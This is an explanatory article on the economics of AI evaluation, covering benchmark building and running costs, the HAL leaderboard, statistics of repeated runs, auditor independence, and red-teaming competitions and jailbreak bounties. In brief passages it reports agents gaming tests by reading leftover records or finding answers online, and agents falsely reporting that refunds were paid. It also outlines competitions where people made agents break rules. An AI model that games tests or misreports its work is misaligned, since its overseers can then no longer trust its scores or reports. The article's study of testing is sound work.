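# Who pays for AI evaluation, and how budgets and deadlines shape the testing

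## What AI testing involves and who can pay for it

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an artificial intelligence system can do and how it behaves. The companies that build AI models evaluate them during development and before release, and government institutes, non-profit groups, universities and large customers also run tests. The results guide decisions about what to release and what to buy, and they have begun to matter in law. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2026 Illinois statute provide for evaluation by outsiders.

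Early tests of language models mostly consisted of one question and one answer. Many tests now examine agents, which are AI models that act over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Somebody has to pay for the software, simulated workplace, computing, expert labour and time needed to test an agent. The budget affects how many tasks the test contains, how often the tester repeats it and whether anyone checks the result.

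### From a task to a published score

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can handle its refunds. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a similar case.

The tester first writes tasks. A task is a single problem with a defined starting point and criteria for success. For example, a shop's customer complains about a broken kettle, and the agent must confirm who the customer is, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Good tasks are hard to write. By Anthropic's standard, two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt passed, and the tester should keep a worked solution that proves the task is possible. Reviewers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could require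 a script without specifying where to save it, while the checking program looked in one place, so an agent could do the job and still fail. The shop also needs tasks in which the right answer is to refuse, because without them it may end up with an agent that refunds everyone.

The agent then needs an environment, which is the simulated computer, website or workplace where the test takes place. Here it is a copy of the shop with made-up customers, orders and payments. The tester has to reset it before every attempt. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records that earlier attempts had left behind.

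A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold, a program that passes it information, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. The harness is separate software that assigns the tasks, runs many of them at once, records every step and scores the outcome. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. In the refund test, each rollout also needs a second AI model to play the customer, which adds to the cost.

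A grader decides whether a rollout succeeded. The cheapest grader is a few lines of code that check the shop's database for the refund. The agent's own report isn't enough, because an agent can write that it has paid the customer when it hasn't. For qualities such as politeness, the tester can have another AI model apply written criteria. That costs more than code, and the tester has to compare the model's grades with those of human experts, who are the slowest and most expensive graders.

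Agents do not behave the same way every time, so a single pass over the tasks gives a noisy score. If an agent has a 60% chance of success at every task, one pass over 50 tasks produces a score with a standard error of about seven percentage points. Five passes reduce the error to about three points, at five times the cost. Repeats also show how consistent an agent is. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), which matters to a shop with thousands of customers.

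Some of the work needs people. A human baseline is a measure of how well people do the same tasks, used for comparison. The baseline for RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from the non-profit evaluator METR, took 71 attempts by experts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face. A red team is a group of people or programs that try to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault. A red-teamer at the shop might pose as a manager and talk the agent into a $5,000 refund.

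Someone should also read the records of the model's attempts before the score is published, and a tester without time to do this may publish a misleading score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold.

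The score then appears on a leaderboard, in a paper or in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different procedures. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 essay by the writer of OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, reports that Anthropic averaged its results on that benchmark over 5 runs for one model, 25 for a later one and 5 again after that, while OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks.

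### Building, running and maintaining a test

A simple formula covers the money:

**total = build + maintenance + (models × tasks × repeats × cost per rollout)**

The build cost includes the tasks, environment, graders, harness and human baseline. The cost per rollout includes grading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop spends $40,000 to build a test of 50 tasks and $10,000 on a year's upkeep. It runs each task 5 times on each of 4 models, at $5 per rollout. That makes 4 × 50 × 5 = 1,000 rollouts, which cost $5,000. The total is $55,000, most of it for building. If longer tasks raised the cost to $100 per rollout, running the test would cost $100,000 and the total would be $150,000.

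Tests get more expensive to build as models improve, because a useful test must contain problems that the best systems still find hard. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this cost rises faster and faster because few experts can write such problems. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. These professionals earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience. The data support the claim that harder tasks cost more, but don't show that the cost accelerates. The company also has a commercial interest in its experts being seen as scarce.

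The running cost depends on how much text the agent reads and writes. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, and an agent that opens long files and retries failed steps uses many tokens. Testing one agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 takes 445 rollouts, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. For a different set of eight benchmarks, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent at roughly $800. A large company can easily afford that once, but a team improving an agent pays again after each change to the instructions, the scaffold or the model, and each altered version counts as another model in the formula. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes development cycles with dozens of these test runs.

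A tester could save money by waiting, but would then learn what a model can do at about the time many other people can afford to use it. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, while thorough and timely testing of the newest capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

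Maintenance is the part that newcomers tend to forget. One reason for it is saturation: once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Scores on SWE-bench Verified went from 30% to more than 80% in about a year, by Anthropic's account. Leakage is the other reason. Public test questions often end up in the text on which developers train their models, as *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes, and a model can then score well from memory. Esposito and Zhang put both effects into one expression for how well a task separates the leading models:

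**discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)**

Here θ is the difficulty of the task, c is the capability of the best models, and z runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the task has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and capability match. A task contributes little if it is far too easy or far too hard, and nothing if it has fully leaked. Since c keeps rising, a fixed set of tasks loses value even if nobody leaks it, and its owner has to buy harder replacements. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a dilemma: secrecy slows the leakage, but outsiders then have to trust the tester's account of what the test contains. Esposito and Zhang would keep the live tasks secret and publish the procedures for writing, checking and retiring them.

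### The possible payers

**Developers** pay for most of the testing that appears in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classed 68% of them as internal, meaning that the company that built the system ran them. Developers test to find faults before their customers do, to learn whether a new model improves on the last one, and to get high scores they can advertise. When a developer brings in a third-party evaluator, a tester from outside the company, it may pay in money or in model credits, which are free or discounted use of its models.

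**Governments** want to know about threats to national security and whether companies obey the law. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a government can get tests developed: lead the work itself, collaborate with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave it to AI companies.

**Donors** generally want knowledge the public can use, including about dangers no customer would pay to study. Their money has sustained many outside testers, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that it is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

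**Customers** want to know whether a system works on their own tasks, and large buyers already run private tests to find out, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. They have little reason to publish the results, which would help competitors choose a system.

**Academic groups** want findings that other researchers can reproduce and build on, and they usually have the least to spend. OpenAI made a reduced version of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate published research, because many groups could not afford the full one. The reduced version halves the cost of the rollouts by not running the agent's code, so it cannot test whether the replication works.

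### Why shared tests lack money and paid testers lack independence

A public benchmark is what economists call a public good. One group's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and its builder cannot easily exclude those who have not paid. Esposito and Zhang model the consequence. Let V be the value of a valid test to everyone who relies on it, and let α be the fraction, less than one, that the builder can capture. Society gains from further spending on the test as long as V rises by more than the cost, but the builder stops earlier, when αV no longer rises by more than the cost. In a hypothetical case, renewing a benchmark costs $100,000 and is worth $300,000 to all its users together, but the builder captures only a fifth of that, or $60,000, and so lets the benchmark decay.

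The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that α is below one. How serious the shortfall is depends on how far below one α is, which Esposito and Zhang do not measure. Builders do get some return. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) mentions visibility and better knowledge of which AI systems suit their own work. These rewards probably come more readily to people who launch a benchmark than to people who repair one. The same paper treats who maintains benchmarks and who pays for the computing as open questions.

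The argument also does not predict a shortage of every kind of benchmark, because companies have good reason to fund tests on which their own products do well. They can tilt a test by choosing which abilities it covers. Nor does the argument imply that total spending is low, since the field can overspend on running tests while neglecting their upkeep. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests because hardly anyone publishes detailed records that the next tester could reuse.

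A third-party evaluator working under contract is paid by someone with a stake in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may gradually come to approve whatever they see, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The bias may be unconscious. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

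Some conflict of interest would still remain if developers paid evaluators nothing. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside testing voluntarily and decide who gets access to their next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid offending them. Evaluators' staff may also own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht proposes that evaluators work as ordinary commercial contractors, with government institutes and civil society groups commissioning the tests.

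How much the conflict matters depends on who uses the result. A company that wants to repair its product gains nothing from a flattering private report, but regulators, customers and the public have to rely on a report they did not commission. The Illinois statute requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year, which creates steady demand for audits and also makes each developer its auditor's client.

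### Why testing is easy to cut

Engineers check a product in two ways, verification and validation. NASA defines verification as showing that a product meets each of its written requirements, and validation as showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment. At the shop, verification would confirm that the agent never refunds more than $100. Validation would test whether real customers, some of them angry or vague, get the refunds they should. An agent can pass verification and fail validation if whoever wrote the requirements forgot something.

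NASA advises validation throughout the design, while corrections are still cheap. But the complete system can only be tested once it is built, and by then the deadline is close. Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, recommended that software projects reserve half their schedule for testing, split equally between early component tests and tests of the whole system. Few of the projects he examined had planned for that much, but most ended up spending half their time on testing. Many were on schedule until the system test, so managers learned of the delay just before delivery, when the project had its full staff and its highest daily cost. Brooks warned that if managers neither reschedule nor formally drop part of the job, it will shrink unannounced through hasty design and incomplete testing. He was generalising from his own experience and a handful of company records, but the pattern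 is easy to recognise in AI. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical test with ten planned runs, three of which fail for technical reasons in the hectic weeks before a launch. Everyone else is ready to release the model, so the company reports an average over five runs instead of starting again.

Testing is also vulnerable to cuts because its main benefit is a failure that does not happen. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. They found that staff under pressure skipped maintenance and improvement work to free time for production. Output rose at once and the damage appeared only later, so the shortcut looked like a success. The damage then put staff further behind, which increased the pressure to take shortcuts.

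Those cases concern maintenance and process improvement. Testing differs from both because it sometimes finds a fault that everyone can see. When a test finds nothing, the only visible results are the expense and the delay. Anthropic argues that good tests pay for themselves because a team that has them can adopt a new model in days, while competitors without them need weeks, but it concedes that "costs are visible upfront while benefits accumulate later". A product team may see those benefits after a few months, but when a test guards against a rare disaster, whoever approved the budget may never find out whether the money did any good.

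## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the cost of running tests on AI agents

A team at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents that lists the cost of each test next to the score. Testers rarely publish their costs, so HAL is a useful record of what an academic group can afford. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they ran 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000.

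The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, setting up one of them could take a person a week, because benchmarks differ in their data formats and scoring methods. In HAL's harness, an agent needs only one standard function, which receives a task and returns an answer. The harness starts a separate virtual machine for each task, records the price of every call to the model and shuts the machine down afterwards. Hundreds of machines can run at once, so a test that would take weeks if the tasks ran one at a time takes hours. The harness does not reduce the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

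Princeton University's *HAL* website lists two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and three Princeton programmes as the project's backers. It also lists OpenAI and Google as donors of model credits. Both companies have models on the leaderboard, but the team publishes its rollout records, so outsiders can check the scores. The $40,000 covers only computing, not the working time of the paper's 31 authors, who wrote much of the software from scratch.

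### From $1.84 a rollout to $2,829 a run

Dividing $40,000 by 21,730 gives an average of about $1.84 per rollout. The average rollout used around 115,000 tokens, as much text as a novel. But the average is a poor guide for planning a budget because costs vary widely. In a run, one agent attempts every task in a benchmark once. A run on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. The figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which also gives ranges for HAL's other benchmarks. The last column of the table below shows the top of each range divided by the number of tasks.

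| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Cost of one run | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses and plots data | 102 | $0.19–$77 | $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses live websites | 300 | $5–$1,610 | $5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published results | 45 | $2–$510 | $11.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs faults in software | 50 | $4–$1,600 | $32.00 |

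Much of the spread in costs comes from token prices. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40, less than a hundredth as much.

Long tasks increase the difference because a typical scaffold sends the model the whole record so far at each step, which makes the cost grow faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100. Developers reduce this cost by charging less for text that the model has recently read. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Anthropic's cut in this price, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, took about $1.40 off the average task with Claude Fable 5.1, which then cost $3.76. HAL's cost figures leave out the discount for one scaffold,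 SWE-Agent, so some of its figures for software repair are too high.

The scaffold affects the cost of a test because it determines how many steps the agent takes and how much text the model sees at each one. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called Browser-Use scored 40% for $1,577, while OpenAI's GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the model changed too, so the comparison cannot show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from each. The two scores are also too close to rank, since each has a standard error of almost three points over 300 tasks. A project called Exgentic provides better evidence on scaffolds. In its $22,000 series of tests, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent set-ups.

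Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's o3 scored 9.2% for $111, and its smaller o4-mini, with a simpler scaffold, got the same score for $1.74. The GAIA run that cost about $2,800 scored 28.5%, while another agent reached 57.6% for $1,686. Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they write while working out an answer. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

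### What the budget left out

The Princeton team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web. It estimated that the run would cost about $20,000, half what the entire project cost, and tested the cheaper Sonnet 4 instead. Opus 4.1 offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the eight benchmarks where the team did run it. The missing result therefore probably matters little to a buyer on a tight budget, but nobody knows whether Opus 4.1 would have scored highest.

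For most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the team could afford only one run, so it could not calculate a margin of error from repeated runs. It also lacked the computing budget to replay failed rollouts with an error corrected, which would show whether that error had caused the failure. Anthropic also capped spending at $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, so larger tests needed special approval.

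Reading the records was one of the most valuable parts of the project. The team used AI models to search 2,184 of them for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of the results by hand. They found that one customer-service scaffold, taken from the benchmark's official repository, contained examples from the test. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard them all. They also found eight cases in which a web agent had located the benchmark's answers online, and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. None of this was visible from the scores alone, and more runs of the same faulty test would have made the scores more precise without correcting them.

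HAL later stopped adding new models. According to a notice on its website, the team is now focusing on measuring reliability. The leaderboard had reached 26,597 rollouts by April 2026 and still showed that number in November. The newest model among its top entries was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The team has not cited cost as the reason for the pause, but measuring reliability means running the same tasks many times, which uses money that could otherwise go to testing new models.

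### Why question-and-answer tests shrink and agent tests do not

Evaluation was already expensive before agents. In 2022 Stanford University released HELM, a test of 30 language models on 42 kinds of question. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts its total cost at roughly $100,000, with charges for a single commercial model ranging from $85 to $10,926. Perlitz and colleagues later found that testers could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. In their method, every model takes a small test first, and only the leaders are tested in detail.

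Such large cuts work because a question-and-answer benchmark has far more questions than it needs. MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, has about 14,000. A score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, much finer than most comparisons require. A random sample of 100 questions would raise the error to 5 points. A method called tinyBenchmarks chooses 100 questions that represent the rest and uses a statistical model of question difficulty, which brings the error down to about 2%. Most questions do little to separate models, because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong.

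Agent benchmarks have no such surplus. One with 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and each rollout is long and its result depends partly on luck. The best method the article reports cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents have passed, since tasks that every agent passes or fails cannot affect a ranking. A reliable ranking is not always enough, because a government that needs to know whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack has to test that attack.

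Tests that involve training a model can hardly be made smaller. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets from physics and biology for testing new designs of AI model. The tester trains the design on each dataset at five settings for 12 hours each, which adds up to 960 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and costs about $2,400. Leaving out datasets would save money but narrow what the test covers. An alternative is to do the training once and publish the results for others to look up. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods of designing neural networks, provides such results, which took more than 100 years of processor time to produce.

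### PaperBench and MLE-bench, item by item

Two OpenAI benchmarks show where the money goes in long tests. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In MLE-bench, it enters 75 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. The costs below are for one run with OpenAI models from 2024, at the prices of that period. The processor costs assume $1.50 an hour.

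| | PaperBench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Model use | $8,000 | about $2,800 |
| Processor time | $360 (240 hours) | $2,700 (1,800 hours) |
| Grading | $1,320 | not counted |
| Total | about $9,700 | about $5,500 |
| Total per task | about $484 | about $73 |

Model use makes up more than four fifths of the cost of running PaperBench, so cheaper tokens would cut that cost sharply. They would cut the cost of MLE-bench by a smaller share, because half the money is spent on processors that train models for a full day per competition.

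Grading is also a large expense in PaperBench. A short program can grade a Kaggle competition entry by applying the competition's numerical scoring rule, but a replicated paper has no such rule, so PaperBench breaks the 20 papers down into 8,316 criteria and an AI model judges each one. With the small model o3-mini as the judge, grading costs $66 per paper. With the larger o1, it would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice as much as the attempts. The reduced version of PaperBench, which does not run the agent's code, lowers the cost of grading to $10 per paper and the total cost to about $4,200.

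A publishable study usually compares several models and repeats each test. Testing six models three times each would cost about $100,000 on MLE-bench and more than $150,000 on PaperBench.

### What repeated runs can and cannot buy

A benchmark score depends on luck in two ways. The benchmark's builder happened to choose these tasks and not others, and the agent happened to do well or badly on each attempt. Suppose the benchmark has n tasks and the agent attempts each one k times. Then:

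**variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)**

B is the between-task variance, which measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. W is the within-task variance, which measures how much the agent's results vary when it repeats the same task, averaged over all tasks. For a pass-or-fail task with success probability p, the within-task variance is p(1 − p). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Since k appears only in the second term, repeating tasks reduces the noise from the agent's behaviour but doesn't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

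An agent with a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half would average 60%, with a B of 0.09 and a W of 0.15. The table gives the standard error of that average in percentage points. One column is for results used to estimate how well the agent does on a wider kind of work, with the tasks as a sample. The other leaves out B because it covers only the agent's performance on these exact tasks.

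| Design | Rollouts | Error for the wider kind of work | Error for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 50 tasks, 3 times each | 150 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 tasks, 8 times each | 400 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Even unlimited repeats of the 50 tasks would leave an error of 4.2 points in estimating how an agent performs on the wider kind of work. New tasks are more informative than repeats, but someone has to write and check them. Repeats are more useful when a leaderboard compares agents on the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

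*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that a statistically credible version of HAL would need eight runs of everything, raising the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. That figure is correct if prices stay the same, but there is no statistical reason to choose eight runs in particular. In the example above, three runs achieve nearly three quarters of the improvement that eight do. Running all of HAL three times would add $80,000 to the original cost, while running it eight times would add $280,000. Different benchmarks can also have different numbers of runs. Eight runs of ScienceAgentBench, at HAL's average of $13 each, cost about $104, while eight of Online Mind2Web cost more than $3,600. A careful tester would repeat the cheap benchmarks freely and repeat the expensive ones only for agents whose scores are close and for tasks with uncertain outcomes.

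The case for eight runs is stronger when measuring reliability. The article cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent passed 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have passed under 2% in all eight (0.6⁸). The agent in the example, with its mixture of easy and hard tasks, would pass 22%. So the real agent probably handled some tasks consistently and others erratically, which a single run could not have shown.

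Commercial testers also limit how often they repeat tests. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. It runs a set of 40 physics problems five times and three coding and science sets of 66 to 132 tasks three times each, but it asks its 3,000 factual questions only once. It also runs AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office tasks, only once, possibly because of the price, even though the set is similar in size to those run three times and has one of the largest weights in the index. In July 2026 each task cost $17.79 with Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which works out at about $1,600 for one pass and $8,100 for five.

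### Testing the newest models costs more while old abilities get cheaper

Artificial Analysis has paid to test most of the leading models since early 2025, so its spending shows how prices have changed. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article, reports that the company spent $2,767 to test OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks and $109 to test GPT-4o. Testing o1 cost more because it was a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. It produced 44 million tokens, compared with 5.5 million for GPT-4o, and each token cost more.

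The cost for a top model did not rise steadily after that. A full run of the index cost $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The technology news site The Decoder reported costs of $2,486 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the company keeps changing the tests. The June figure also predates the company's change to its accounts to show the discount for text the model has recently read.

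In late 2026, testing a leading model on the index still costs thousands of dollars. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the OpenAI model, released in September, wrote 54.3 million tokens at its highest effort setting. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $2,715, before any charge for the text the model read. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page reports 110 million tokens, or $5,500 at the same price.

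A tester can spend much less by choosing a lower effort setting, but the result changes. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote 10.3 million tokens, which cost $515, and scored 43 on the index instead of 57. At the medium setting, the tokens cost $910 and the score was 52. A tester with a small budget could report honestly on a model and still underestimate what a user with more money can get from it. For this reason, METR treats an agent's score as a function of spending in a July 2026 note, and warns that a score at one fixed budget is incomplete when performance keeps rising with cost.

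Harder tests cost more to run even when the model and its token prices stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task for GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 in September and at $6.24 on the new version of its index, launched in October. Some of the increase may come from a change in how the company weights the average, but the new version also gives more weight to long agent tasks. The company replaced the old tests because they were becoming too easy for the best models.

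Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling, and newer estimates are near the low end of Cottier's range. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses Artificial Analysis's data, puts the latest year's fall at about 30-fold. In HAL's own results, the GAIA run that cost about $2,800 and scored 28.5% used o3, a model from April 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, scored 74.5% for $178 with the same general-purpose scaffold from the HAL team.

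Both trends can hold because they concern the cost of different things. Last year's abilities are cheap to study, but a group that wants to know what the newest model can do has to pay that model's prices and run it on tests hard enough to challenge it, at settings high enough to show its full ability.

### Paying once for the same result

Testers could avoid some of the overlapping runs described in the previous section by sharing complete results instead of single scores. Every Eval Ever, a project of the research group EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for these results. The project specifies what a record must contain, checks that submissions comply, and converts files from popular harnesses, including Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute maintains. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection on Hugging Face. With records like these, a group studying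 PaperBench could reuse someone else's $9,500 baseline run and spend its own money on a new question.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, whose writers use the format themselves, claims that using each expensive result just twice would save more than every compression technique combined. This is doubtful for agent benchmarks, because using every result twice halves the cost per use, and dropping the easiest and hardest tasks already saves at least as much. The claim is more plausible for tests that involve training models, for which no general compression method exists.

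Old results can also mislead. Kapoor and colleagues found that the company Together AI had replaced the model DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so tests run before and after the change measured different models. Another service could send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions, which can affect the scores. A shared record is therefore useful only if it includes the date, the supplier and the exact settings.

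Full records also make it easier for test questions to leak. The Princeton team encrypts its records and gives readers a program to unlock them, which stops automated collection but not a determined person. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) says that tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of its index. Anyone who doubts a score on those tests has to pay for a test of their own.

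## Red-teaming competitions and bounties, and the cost of human testers

Most of the cost of running a benchmark is computing, but red-teaming takes a lot of human time because testers are looking for faults that nobody has listed yet. Developers and governments buy that time by offering prizes in open competitions, posting bounties for a particular kind of fault, or hiring specialists.

### The 2025 agent competition

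From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition for AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the main sponsor, and the co-sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations. In one, a medical clerk agent had to keep patients' records private. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The prize pool was $171,800, or about 9.5 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success.

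The second figure understates the cost of finding failures. With 22 models and 44 situations, there were only 968 combinations to break, so the 62,000 successful attacks include many repeats. The prize money comes to $177 per combination. Repeats have some value, because two people may break the same agent in different ways, but the organisers kept only 4,700 attacks for the benchmark they built afterwards, or about $37 in prize money for each attack kept.

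The count may also be too high, because AI judges assessed each submission and AISI's experts reviewed cases only on appeal. Participants had reason to appeal wrong rejections but not to report wrong acceptances. The organisers applied a stricter AI judge before choosing attacks for the benchmark.

The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the money as follows:

| Prize | Total | What earned it |
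|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | A high rank by number of different combinations broken |
| Share per success | $45,000 | Any success, until 15,000 had shared a pool |
| First to finish | $25,800 | Being first to break one model in all of a wave's situations |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that a model refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | A first success by a new participant |

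Most of these rules rewarded quick success. Speed decided ties, and once 15,000 successes shared a $15,000 pool, each was worth a dollar, however serious the failure. One rule had the opposite effect, because participants could score only once for each combination and soon ran out of ways to score on the easy models. In Gray Swan's (2025) results, the three most robust models averaged about 109,000 chats each, while the three weakest averaged about 66,000. The top five participants tied at 924 successes each, probably because they had no combinations left to score on.

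Only 161 people received cash, and the top ten took 31% of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 equates about 100,000 attempts in a later bounty with roughly 1,000 hours of effort. At that pace, the 2025 competition would have taken 18,000 hours and paid less than $10 an hour. The later tasks were probably slower, so the true rate may have been higher, but few participants can have earned a professional wage.

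Besides money, the competition offered its top ten fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, a Forbes report on Gray Swan's testers, describes a security engineer at a games company who at first took part for fun and entered more than 1,000 challenges in under a year. A sponsor gets this labour cheaply as long as people enjoy the work or hope it will lead to a job.

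### What the prize money leaves out

Gray Swan's staff had to write the 44 situations, build simulated tools for the agents, run the website and analyse the results. Somebody also had to pay to run the models for 1.8 million chats, and to run the AI judges. None of the organisers has published these costs, but an invented example shows how much they could matter. If each chat cost five cents, the chats would add $90,000. Three months' work by four staff, each paid $150,000 a year, would add $150,000. The total would be about $412,000, or $6.64 per success.

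Governments paid for part of the judging. AISI's staff helped calibrate the AI judges and handled every appeal, and the American government's testing institute was a co-judge. Having government judges also made the result more credible, because three of the sponsors were companies whose models were being attacked.

The sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks, which they could use to test their next models. Seven of the 22 models were anonymous in the published results at their developers' request. The results for those seven are of little help to customers choosing between products, who can't tell which company made each model.

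Competitions also have to be repeated because developers soon replace the models tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a follow-up in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan ran six rounds of that competition between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with leading AI companies that offers $300,000, Gray Swan's largest prize pool so far.

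### Bounties pay for something new

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many different prohibited requests, so an attacker could reuse it. Developers usually reserve their largest bounties for universal jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that were both "novel" and "universal", and later raised the maximum to $25,000.

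OpenAI's rewards have also risen. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top reward for only five questions. Three months later, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000. The increase suggests that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, although the companies also have more to spend and more to lose.

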